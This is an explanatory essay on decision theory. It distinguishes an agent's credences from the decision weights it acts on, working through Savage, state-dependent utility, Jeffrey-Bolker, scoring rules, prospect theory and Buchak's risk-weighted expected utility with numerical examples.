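# Credence and decision weight: when the numbers an agent acts on are not its beliefs

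## Credence, utility and decision weight

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. Under the standard rule, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by a number between 0 and 1, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. Most writers read this number as a degree of belief, or how confident the agent is that the outcome will happen. Economists and philosophers have studied several cases where that reading is doubtful. The number may instead express how the agent feels about risk, how much importance it gives to one moral theory among several, or how much it cares about a copy of itself or about one possible world rather than another. The difference matters in practice because evidence bears on a belief in a way that it does not bear on a feeling about risk.

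### Expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that something is true. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act A combines the two:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o given A) is the probability of an outcome if the agent does A, and U(o) is its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and gives the outcomes these utilities:

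| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 (dry, but encumbered) | 5 (dry, but encumbered) |
| Leave it at home | 0 (wet) | 10 (dry and free) |

Suppose the chance of rain is 30%. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it scores 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, for an expected score of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the walker should leave it. At a 60% chance of rain, the expected score for leaving it falls to 4, so the walker should take it. The two options score the same when the chance of rain is 50%.

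The gaps between the utilities matter as well as their order. With rain still at 60%, the encyclopedia entry changes the utilities from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8. The walker ranks the outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, much as they are on a thermometer. Most decision theorists today take utility to measure preference, not pleasure, so an agent that maximises it need not be selfish.

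The probabilities are open to interpretation too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many theorists take them to be the agent's own credences, but the mathematics works equally well with objective chances or with the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants.

### The number that does the multiplying

A decision weight is the number by which an agent multiplies the value of an outcome when it chooses, whatever that number expresses. In the textbook case, the decision weight is the agent's credence. Problems arise when an observer has to infer an agent's credences from its choices.

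Suppose a walker, Ruth, hears a forecast of a 30% chance of rain and takes her umbrella anyway. She would take even a heavier one, until the extra nuisance lowered her utility by one unit. An observer who assumes the utilities in the table can infer that taking the umbrella scores one unit more than leaving it. Leaving it must therefore score 4, which means that Ruth gives rain a weight of 0.6.

Ruth's credence in rain may be 0.6, because she has looked at the sky and decided that the forecaster is wrong. Or it may be 0.3, like the forecaster's, and she may mind getting wet far more than the observer assumed. If getting wet has a utility of −10 for her, leaving the umbrella scores 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4, the same total as before, so she makes the same choice with the same strength of preference. In that case, the 0.6 was never her number and came from the observer's mistake about her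 values. A third possibility is that her credence is 0.3 and she minds the wet no more than the table implies, but she still multiplies by 0.6 because her policy is to plan for bad weather, which makes 0.6 her decision weight but not her credence. There is a general proof that the same choices fit many different pairs of beliefs and values.

Even when the stakes are in money, a choice can reflect either the agent's credence or its utilities. In *Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on making real decisions with explicit probabilities, Karnofsky considers travel insurance that costs $10 and refunds a $500 fare. At a 1% chance of needing it, the policy is worth $5 and the traveller should decline. A traveller who buys it acts as if the chance were at least 2%. That may be the traveller's real estimate, or the traveller may find losing $500 more than fifty times as bad as losing $10. Karnofsky thinks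 much of the appeal of explicit numbers is that they separate beliefs from values. People can then look for evidence or wait and see when they disagree about the facts, and can at least be open about any disagreement over what matters.

### Why deep uncertainty makes the question pressing

We can check fairly well whether Ruth's number for rain is a forecast by counting how often it rained on a hundred days when her number was 0.6. If she is calibrated, meaning that events she rates at 60% happen about 60% of the time, it will have rained on around sixty of them. If it rained on only thirty, either she is a poor forecaster or the 0.6 was not a forecast.

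Many important decisions are made under deep uncertainty, with no relevant past cases to count. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the policy research organisation RAND, describes this as a condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces at work are related, what probabilities to give the key variables, or how to value the results. Long-range climate planning is a standard example. A planner who gives a catastrophic scenario a weight of 0.2 may be stating a belief about the climate or may have decided to be cautious, and counting past climates cannot show which.

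Writers disagree about how far the lack of frequencies extends. Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, doubts that anyone could apply a frequency view to a question as particular as whether the war between Russia and Ukraine would end in 2026, since there is no obvious class of similar events. Karnofsky is more hopeful, because forecasters can pool many unlike questions and check whether the things they called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. Pooling helps test the forecaster, but it doesn't show whether any individual number is right. It also works only for questions that are resolved while someone is still recording the results. For other questions, the evidence has to come from how the number itself behaves.

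### Four tests for belief

Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* sets out the standard picture, on which beliefs change more or less automatically when the believer meets information that bears on their truth, and nobody can adopt a belief at will because it would be useful. If the forecast drops from 30% to 5%, Ruth's credence should drop with it, while her dislike of wet clothes stays the same.

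A weight that ignores evidence fails this test and is clearly not a belief, but a weight that follows the evidence perfectly may still contain something besides belief. Suppose Ruth's 0.6 combines a credence of 0.3 with some extra concern for the rainy case, and her barometer then gives a reading twice as likely before rain as before a dry day. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, doubles the odds on rain. A credence of 0.3 (odds of 3 to 7) rises to about 0.46, and a weight of 0.6 (odds of 3 to 2) rises to 0.75. As long as the extra concern multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, here 3.5, Ruth's weight changes exactly as a pure belief that started at 0.6 would.

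The next test is whether some fact could show that the number is mistaken. In Soter's account, a person who comes to think that a belief is false has already stopped holding it. One wet afternoon does not refute a credence of 0.3 in rain, but a long record can count against such credences. Matolcsi gives the example of a man who assigns a 50% chance to Bigfoot standing in the next room. Most people would think the man has got something wrong, which they would not think about a preference for vanilla ice cream. Similarly, no weather record could show that Ruth is wrong to hate wet socks. The test requires only that such a fact could exist, even if nobody may be able to collect it under deep uncertainty.

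Belief should also stay fixed when the stakes change, where stakes are how much the agent has to gain or lose if a given state obtains. Armendt (2007), in *Stake-Invariant Belief*, describes a man, John, who leaves home without bothering about an umbrella and then learns that his sister is spending the day offshore in a small sailboat. Whether there is a storm that afternoon now matters much more to him. If he becomes more confident that there will be one simply because it matters more, his confidence is responding to something other than evidence. But Armendt points out that news about stakes can also be news about the weather, since perhaps his sister would only have gone out with good reason to expect a calm day. John can also reasonably deliberate longer and choose more cautiously when more is at risk. Expected utility theory already includes the sister's danger in the utilities, so John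 would count it twice if he also raised the probability of a storm because of it.

Finally, one number should serve many decisions. Matolcsi observes that an estimate of rain is useful because the same figure can go into decisions about an umbrella, a rain jacket or an investment in farmland. This gives us a way to approach the umbrella puzzle. Suppose Ruth must also decide whether to water her garden before she leaves. Watering takes 5 units of effort, and dry plants on a dry day would be a loss of 10. If she gives rain a probability of 0.6, skipping the job has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should skip it. If she gives it 0.3, the expected loss is 7, so she should water. Her dread of being soaked has no bearing on the garden, so if she carries the umbrella and also waters the plants, her belief is probably nearer 0.3.

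Acting on numbers that fail this last test need not be irrational. Philosophers use the word "acceptance" for taking something as a premise in practical reasoning, whether or not one believes it. In Soter's example, a lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent while believing on the evidence that he is guilty, and she need not accept it at brunch with her friends. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make this kind of context-bound acceptance reasonable, and that an account of practical reasoning needs it alongside belief. Ruth's policy of planning for bad weather looks like a numerical version of the lawyer's premise.

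### Must a credence pass?

Philosophers dispute whether belief must pass these tests. Many people assume, often tacitly, that stakes don't affect belief, and the mathematicians Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti built this assumption into the model of degrees of belief that most later work uses. But Armendt leaves open whether a good model of belief has to include it. Soter also mentions dissent about context from philosophers who think that belief is fragmented, so that a person may draw on different beliefs in different settings.

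Another tradition starts from choice. Ramsey described the degree of a belief, vaguely by his own admission, as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". On the boldest version of this view, a credence is whatever number plays this part in choice. If so, once an observer had Ruth's utilities right, the number that multiplied them would be her credence by definition, and the observer could not test whether the two matched.

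The best-known objection is a thought experiment by Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek. They imagine a Zen monk who has beliefs about which mountain stands across the valley but is indifferent among all things. Two such monks could have different beliefs without ever choosing differently. Elliott (2019) defends the tradition in *Betting against the Zen Monk*. He concedes that the monk defeats any view on which credences are nothing more than the agent's present preferences, but doubts that many people ever held such a view. Ramsey held a different one, that the strength of a belief is a cause of preference. Elliott thinks the link with preference is necessary for saying what credences are and uniquely important for measuring them.

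Even on this more careful view, not every decision weight is a credence. Elliott describes decision theories as deriving preferences from beliefs, desires and, in some cases, a further factor such as an attitude to risk. A multiplier that combines belief with that further factor is not a credence, even for a theorist who begins from choice. The philosopher David Lewis, who belongs to the same tradition, held that the beliefs an interpreter attributes to an agent should make sense given the evidence the agent has had over its life, as well as make sense of its behaviour, so the evidence test still applies.

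### Bets and scoring rules

An agent's elicited probability, the number it states when asked how likely something is, may not match its credence. Two standard methods give the agent a reason to make them match.

One is a bet. Karnofsky suggests imagining a ticket worth $100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The most a person would pay for it and the least they would sell it for, each divided by 100, mark the low and high ends of their credence. If Ruth would buy or sell a rain ticket at exactly $30, her credence in rain is 0.3. The general formula, which Elliott traces to Ramsey, uses utilities in place of dollars:

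P(rain) = [U(ticket) − U($0)] / [U($100) − U($0)]

Dollars can stand in for utilities only if a dollar is worth the same to the bettor however the bet turns out. In Matolcsi's example, a person may turn down generous odds on hyperinflation while thinking it quite likely, because ten dollars would buy very little if it happened. Matolcsi's remedy is a prize whose value does not depend on the event, such as a happy planet appearing so far away that nothing on Earth can affect it. A person who is indifferent between getting the planet if there is hyperinflation and getting it if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.10 has a credence of 0.10.

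The other method is a proper scoring rule, a payment for probability reports under which an agent that cares only about the expected payment does best by reporting its credence. The most familiar is the quadratic score. Ruth reports a number r and receives 1 − (x − r)² dollars, where x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. If her credence is 0.3, her expected payment is

1 − [0.3 × (1 − r)² + 0.7 × r²] = 0.79 − (r − 0.3)²

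which is highest when r is 0.3. Reporting 0.6 would cut her expected payment from 79 cents to 70. The same algebra works for any other credence. It does assume that the payment is all she cares about, and a forecaster who values a dollar more on wet days, or who gains from what other people do when they hear the forecast, may do better by reporting some other number.

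## Why choices alone do not reveal beliefs

The best-known method for working out beliefs from choices assumes that a prize is worth the same to the agent whatever happens. Bets and scoring rules rely on the same assumption. Without it, even a complete record of what an agent would choose is compatible with almost any set of credences.

### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage published this method in 1954. He describes a decision in terms of states, which are ways the world might be that the agent cannot control, and acts, which assign an outcome to every state. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, assigns "wet" to rain and "dry and free" to no rain. The agent ranks all possible acts, and Savage lists six axioms for the ranking, such as that anyone who prefers f to g and g to h also prefers f to h. He proved that an agent whose ranking satisfies all six chooses as if it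 were maximising

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. The axioms fix the utility function u except for its zero point and unit, and they fix the probability function P completely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses a coin to explain how preferences can determine a unique set of beliefs. If you would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, you presumably think heads is more likely. But this follows only if you would enjoy the prize equally either way. In Savage's formula, the utility u depends on the outcome but not on the state, so the probability P is unique only among representations that give a prize the same utility in every state.

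Two of Savage's axioms seem to guarantee this. One requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and the other requires that the size of a prize not affect which event the agent prefers to bet on. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) tests them on a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and a decision theorist offers him bets to find out what he thinks of her chances.

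Suppose his credence in her survival is 0.5, and her death would make him cautious, so that x dollars would then be worth √x to him instead of x. He can bet either that she dies or that she survives and a one-in-five draw succeeds. With a prize of $100, the first bet is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the second. With a prize of $9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers the first. These choices imply opposite rankings of which outcome is more likely, which violates the axiom about prize size. The theorist can therefore see that something is wrong, but other kinds of grief would produce no such violation.

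### The same choices from different beliefs

State-dependent utility is utility for the same prize that differs with the state in which the agent receives it. Write u(s, x) for the utility of prize x in state s, and p(s) for the agent's credence in s. Now take any other probability function q that is positive on the same states. Multiplying and dividing by q(s) gives

p(s) × u(s, x) = q(s) × [u(s, x) × p(s)/q(s)]

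An agent with credences q and the utilities in the square brackets gives every act exactly the same expected utility as the original agent, and so makes all the same choices. No number of further bets can tell the two agents apart. (Philosophers who weigh rival moral theories against each other meet the same rescaling.)

In another of Baccelli's variations, Mr Smith would carry on after his wife's death but enjoy everything half as much. An extra dollar is then worth twice as much to him if she lives:

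| | She lives | She dies |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value of an extra dollar | 2 | 1 |
| Product | 1 | 1/2 |
| Product, rescaled to add up to 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

He thinks she is as likely to live as to die, but a dollar is worth twice as much to him if she lives. He would therefore pay up to $66.67 for a ticket worth $100 if she lives, since the $33.33 he could gain counts double and balances the $66.67 he could lose. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him either way will conclude that his credence in her survival is 2/3. His preferences satisfy all six of Savage's axioms, and the unique probability that represents them in Savage's theorem is also 2/3.

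If nothing would matter to Mr Smith after her death, he would pay up to the full $100, as though he were certain that she would live. Baccelli concludes that we can safely infer very little about belief from such preferences. If an agent still cares what it gets if some event occurs, we can infer that it gives that event a credence above zero, but not which of two events it thinks more likely.

The garden test from the previous section can fail for the same reason. Suppose Ruth's credence in rain is 0.3 and everything, including the effort of watering, matters 3.5 times as much to her on a wet day. Her expected loss is then 0.3 × 3.5 × 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.75 if she waters the plants and 7 if she leaves them alone. She leaves them alone, as she would if she gave rain a probability of 0.6 and cared equally about both kinds of day.

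### The wife's insurance

In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) reverses the roles in Aumann's story and adds numbers. A man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological condition, and his wife privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. She is not averse to risk as such, and she thinks a payout is 90% likely, but she will pay at most $10,000 for the policy.

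An insurer who assumed that money was worth the same to her in both states would infer that she gives paralysis a 10% chance and recovery a 90% chance. In fact she wants money mainly for a future in which she and her husband can enjoy it together. At a premium of $10,000 she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he does not. She is indifferent when

0.1 × 10,000 × (value of a dollar if he recovers) = 0.9 × 90,000 × (value of a dollar if he does not)

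so a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Paying her by the quadratic score would not help, because she would maximise her expected payoff by reporting 90%.

Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along." An obvious repair is to describe the prizes more fully, so that $100,000 with a healthy husband and $100,000 with a paralysed one count as different outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that outcomes in Savage's theory have to include everything that matters to the agent. But his theorem also requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. The wife would have to rank an act that gives her $100,000 and a healthy husband in the state where her husband is paralysed.

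### Jeffrey and Bolker

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory needs no impossible acts. His agent ranks propositions, such as "it rains" or "I go swimming", by how welcome it would find each as news. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition is true. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that such an agent never has to imagine a coin toss that decides tomorrow's weather, since every proposition keeps the probability the agent actually gives it.

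The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the matching theorem, and the probabilities in it are not unique. Let P be the agent's probability function and D its desirability function. A second pair, P′ and D′, represents the same ranking if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that, for every proposition A that the agent ranks,

P′(A) = P(A) × (c × D(A) + d)

D′(A) = (a × D(A) + b) / (c × D(A) + d)

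The numbers a, b, c and d must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, or the new ranking would be reversed or would tie every proposition. Second, c × D(T) + d must equal 1, where T is the proposition certain to be true, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Third, c × D(A) + d must be positive for every A, so that no probability falls to zero or below.

Suppose Ruth gives rain a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −1, and a dry day a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 1.5, which makes D(T) zero. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the probability of a dry day becomes 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7 and its desirability falls to about 0.86, while rain has a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of −2. Ruth's preferences are the same under both descriptions, although she expects rain under the first and a dry day under the second.

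The Jeffrey-Bolker theory allows less freedom than state-dependent utility, where q could be any function that was positive on the right states. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, the change in a proposition's probability depends only on how desirable the proposition is. Good news looks more probable if c is positive and less probable if c is negative.

The freedom disappears if desirability has no upper or lower limit. Any positive c would then violate the third condition for some sufficiently undesirable proposition, and any negative c would violate it for some sufficiently desirable one. So c must be 0, which makes d equal to 1 and P′ equal to P. But it is hard to say what unlimited desirability means. Broome notes that having no best and no worst proposition is not enough, and finds Jeffrey's own criterion opaque. No finite record of choices could establish that desirability is unlimited.

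In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski pictures the transformation as a rotation. Each proposition is an arrow whose horizontal coordinate is its probability and whose vertical coordinate is its probability times its desirability. In one example, a traveller must choose between a left and a right path without knowing which of two worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (desirability 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). She gives all four combinations of path and world the same probability, so going left is better on average.

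Rotating every arrow by 30 degrees keeps left as the better choice. But on the new probabilities, if she goes left, she is about 75% likely to be in Right World, and if she goes right, she is about 69% likely to be in Left World. A commenter on the post objected that a traveller cannot have those beliefs if she thinks her choice of path has no bearing on where the city is. This rules out the rotated probabilities, but only by using one of her beliefs as evidence in addition to her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right to leave this gap, because reasonable conditions on preference should not be enough to settle what someone believes. To make the probabilities unique again, he adds the agent's own judgements about which propositions are more likely, subject to suitable axioms.

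### Picking one pair by convention

Many economists keep Savage's assumption and treat it as a convention. On this view, which Tsakas describes and rejects, all equivalent pairs of probabilities and utilities predict the same choices among acts, so we may as well use the simplest. This is reasonable if we only want to predict what the wife will pay for insurance. But suppose her husband's employer will renew his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, and relies on her for an estimate. The conventional answer is 90% and her real opinion is 10%, so an employer who used the conventional answer would wrongly renew the contract.

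The convention also depends on which prize we treat as constant. Suppose a trader will be paid in dollars or euros and is choosing between bets on two equally likely states. A euro buys one dollar in the first state and two in the second. If we assume that a dollar has the same utility in both states, the trader's bets imply a probability of 1/2 for each state. If we instead assume that a euro has the same utility in both, the same bets imply probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give an economic reason for singling out one distribution when utility varies with the event, but a good reason for us to choose a distribution is not necessarily a reason to think the agent believes it.

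### Using more than ordinary choices

Another response is to collect other kinds of data, such as what people say they would choose if the probabilities were different. Watching the wife's bets change after one piece of news about her husband's illness would not be enough, because her belief and her decision weight would move together, as Ruth's did when she read her barometer. Suppose Mr Smith says that if he knew his wife's chance of survival to be exactly one half, he would still pay $66.67 for the ticket. We can then infer that dollars count double for him if she lives, and divide that factor out of his real bets. But he can only imagine this choice, and Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond actual choices in some such way. That is a problem for economists who accept only choices as evidence.

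Tsakas proposes using real bets on a different question. Suppose that the husband, without knowing it, is in a clinical trial that gives him either a promising drug or a placebo. The organisers tell the wife that the chance of each is 50%. They offer her two sets of bets on which one he got, one settled only if he recovers and the other only if he does not. Once we fix whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which pill he took. Within each set, a dollar is therefore worth the same to her whether she wins or loses, and the factor of 81 cancels.

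Say her bets show that she would give the placebo a probability of 0.125 if he recovered and 0.75 if he did not. If r is her overall probability of recovery during the trial, these figures have to average out to the announced 50%:

0.5 = 0.125 × r + 0.75 × (1 − r)

This gives r = 0.4, from which we can fill in the rest of her beliefs:

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.35 | 0.15 |
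| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A placebo does not change his chances of recovery, so her original credence that he would recover equals her credence given the placebo, 0.05/0.50 = 10%.

The method replaces one assumption that choices cannot test with another, that the wife doesn't care about the pill once she knows the outcome. This assumption would fail if the drug had nasty side effects, but an experimenter can pick a question for which it is plausible. If there is no trial, Tsakas suggests telling the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan who guesses at random. The 50% has to be the share of charlatans among doctors who gave good news, not among all doctors. Otherwise the good news would change her credence that the doctor is an expert, by an amount that depends on the credence we are trying to find.

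The wife also has to follow Bayes's rule, and small errors can change the result. If she gave 0.2 instead of 0.125 for the first figure, the method would put her credence in recovery at 18%. Tsakas proposes measuring people's updating errors separately, which is one of several methods for correcting reports.

### Belief as a real state of mind

All of this assumes that there is a credence to find. In a draft paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott defines realists as people who think that credences are psychologically real, help cause preferences, and do not reduce to them. Realists need not believe that there are numbers in the head. Multiplying all the wife's credences by 10 would only change the unit, like going from metres to decimetres. We could even replace each credence p with 9p + 1, as long as we also changed the expected utility formula to subtract the 1.

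Elliott argues that the state-dependent rewrite is not a change of notation in this sense. A conversion of units applies one rule throughout, so two planks with the same length in metres also have the same length in feet. The rewrite multiplies utilities by p(s)/q(s), which differs between the states, so a prize with a utility of 10 in both states ends up with two different utilities. For a realist, then, two wives who would buy the same insurance can have different psychologies. One might think her husband's recovery 10% likely and value money 81 times as much if he recovers as if he doesn't, while the other thinks recovery 90% likely and values money equally either way.

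This shows what realists are committed to, but it does not prove them right, because it assumes that credence and utility are separate causes of preference. We can often learn about one of them without observing choices, which supports that assumption. Tsakas imagines a leading expert who sees all the information the wife has about her husband's condition and estimates his chance of recovery at 10%. If beliefs should make sense in light of the evidence, as David Lewis held, the estimate is some reason to think that the wife's credence is also 10%. It isn't conclusive, because she might be thinking wishfully and believe the chance is 90%. But an experimenter who inferred a 90% credence from her bets would accuse her of wishful thinking in either case, whereas the clinical trial could distinguish the two cases.

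### Nothing but the product

The last response is to deny that there is anything to find beyond the product of probability and utility. The philosopher Patrick Maher called attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences", a view often known as interpretivism. Lyle Zynda, who shares it, suggested that only what the equivalent representations have in common is real, and took this to be the order in which the agent ranks events by confidence. But interpretivists seem bound to count state-dependent rewrites as equivalent too, and then the representations don't share even that order, since q can reverse it.

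For some purposes, the product of probability and value is enough. Another commenter on *Probability is real and value is complex* gives the example of finance, where analysts routinely price derivatives with "risk-neutral" probabilities. These combine how likely a state of the market is with how much an extra dollar is worth in it, and analysts can get the price right without separating the two.

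The clinical trial is harder for this view to explain. Suppose the wife can also bet on whether her husband got the placebo, and the bet pays out in a year whether or not he has recovered. To find her decision weights, we multiply both figures for recovery in the table by 81. The placebo then makes up only about 14% of the total, so she will bet as though the chance of a placebo were 14%. Yet the organisers have told her that it is 50%, and she believes them. An interpretivist can reply that "she believes them" adds nothing to a full account of how she would bet. But she could tell the 50% figure to a friend with no stake in her husband's health, who could use it to bet sensibly, while the 14% figure would be useless to that friend.

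## Weights that express attitudes to risk and ambiguity

The paralysed man's wife had decision weights that differed from her credences because money was worth more to her in one state than in the other. Weights and credences can also differ when a prize is worth the same in every state, because the agent may dislike risk or ambiguity. Disliking ambiguity means disliking bets on events whose chances one does not know.

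### Prospect theory

The term "decision weight" entered general use with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people see outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, and multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the weights from the choices of 25 graduate students. A computer showed each student a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, with a list of sure amounts to compare with it. The median student treated a 5% chance of $100 as worth $14 and a 95% chance as worth $78. Tversky and Kahneman summarised such choices with the function

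w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, w(p) equals p. The median estimate of γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a gain, 0.01^0.61 is about 0.060 and 0.99^0.61 is about 0.994, so

w(0.01) = 0.060 / 1.054^1.64 ≈ 0.055

A 1% chance gets a weight of about 5.5%, a 50% chance gets 42%, and a 99% chance gets 91%. Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and they warn that people may either greatly overweight a very small chance or ignore it. The median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10 and a 1% chance of $400 at $12, or 5% and 3% of the prizes.

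A student who gives a 1% chance a weight of 5.5% can sincerely say that the chance is 1%, since the computer has just displayed that figure. The weight also responds to evidence differently from a belief. If news doubles the odds of winning, the student's credence rises from 1% to about 2%, and the weight rises from 5.5% to about 8.1%. A belief that started at 5.5% would rise to 10.5%. (Ruth's weight on rain changed exactly as a belief would, but only because her extra concern multiplied the odds by a fixed factor.) The weights also don't always add up to 1. If a coin toss wins money on heads and loses money on tails, the weights based on the median estimates are 0.42 for heads and 0.45 for tails.

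### The chance of doing at least this well

The 1979 theory applied its function to the probability of each outcome separately, which causes trouble when a gamble has many outcomes. Suppose a gamble has ten equally likely prizes from $91 to $100. On the curve above, each 10% chance gets a weight of about 0.19. The ten weights add up to almost 1.9, so the theory values the gamble far above a sure $100, even though it can never pay more than that. The original theory therefore needed the assumption that people discard such options before weighing them.

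Rank-dependent theories, which the economist John Quiggin and others developed in the 1980s, avoid the problem by applying the function to the probability of getting a given outcome or better. The weight on that outcome is the function's value for that probability minus its value for the probability of getting something strictly better. Tversky and Kahneman adopted this method in their 1992 version of prospect theory.

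They wanted to describe what people do. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, defends a rank-dependent theory as an account of what rational people may do. She calls it risk-weighted expected utility, or REU:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The outcomes are ordered from worst to best, u₁ is the utility of the worst, and P₂ is the probability of getting the second-worst outcome or better. The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The value r(p) is the weight the agent gives to benefits that arrive only in the best share p of cases. If r(p) = p for every p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

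Suppose r(p) = p² and a gamble offers a 50% chance of 100 units of utility and nothing otherwise. The agent is sure of at least 0 and has a 50% chance of 100 more, so the gamble is worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25 to the agent, while its expected utility is 50. The payoffs are already measured in utility, so the agent does not value the later units less than the earlier ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers who would both take one cup over a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first cup but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Under expected utility theory, the second cup must be worth less than the first to both drinkers, whereas Buchak can represent the second drinker's caution with r. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by the economist Matthew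 Rabin as strong evidence that utility cannot explain all reasonable caution. The theorem implies that an expected utility maximiser who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

Buchak's own example is a man choosing between a risky start-up and a dull, stable job with a utility of 4. If r(p) = p², his credences and decision weights for the start-up are:

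| Start-up | Utility | Credence | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Succeeds moderately | 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Succeeds greatly | 6 | 0.29 | 0.0899 |
| Succeeds amazingly | 7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01 but a risk-weighted value of 3.10, so he takes the stable job. His credence that the start-up will fail is 0.2, but failure gets a weight of 0.36 because it is the worst outcome. An observer who read the weights as beliefs would think he gave failure a 36% chance. If he could instead win a prize by betting that the start-up will fail, failure would be the best outcome and would get a weight of 0.2² = 0.04, though his credence would still be 0.2. Buchak proves that if a person's preferences satisfy her axioms, only one probability function and one risk function fit them, so an observer who saw enough of his choices could work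 out that his credence is 0.2. Like Savage's theorem, this result assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state.

### Is it rational to weight outcomes this way?

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case for such weights in 1953. People first choose between A, a 10% chance of $5 million, and B, an 11% chance of $1 million. They then choose between C, a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, and D, $1 million for certain. Most people choose A and D. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B implies that 0.10 × u($5 million) is greater than 0.11 × u($1 million), and preferring D to C implies the opposite.

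Buchak's formula allows both choices. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1, $5 million has a utility of 2, and r(p) = p². Then A is worth 0.02 and B is worth 0.0121, while D is worth 1 and C is worth 0.9901.

The most widely discussed objection is that someone with these preferences will be inconsistent over time and can lose money for certain. Suppose she holds a ticket for C, which is run in two stages. The first draw has an 89% chance of giving her $1 million. Otherwise, she goes on to a second draw with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. She prefers D to C, so she pays a small fee to swap tickets. If the first draw does not come up for the $1 million, D still gives her that sum, but the rest of C is now worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 to her, against 1 for D. So she pays another fee to swap back. Whatever happens, she ends up with what C would have given her, minus at least one fee. She would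 also pay not to learn the result of the first draw before choosing between C and D, although the information is free and could not make an expected utility maximiser worse off.

If she foresees the second swap, she can refuse the first and save the fees, but then she is left with C, which she likes less than D. Buchak argues that no objection, including this one, shows that only expected utility maximisers are rational. In her view, people with Allais's preferences have consistent values and reason consistently towards them. Utilities and probabilities do not determine how much the worse cases should count against the better ones, so everyone, including expected utility maximisers, has to decide that for themselves. The disagreement is largely about whether it is irrational to value a whole gamble in a way that conflicts with how one will value what remains once part of it is over.

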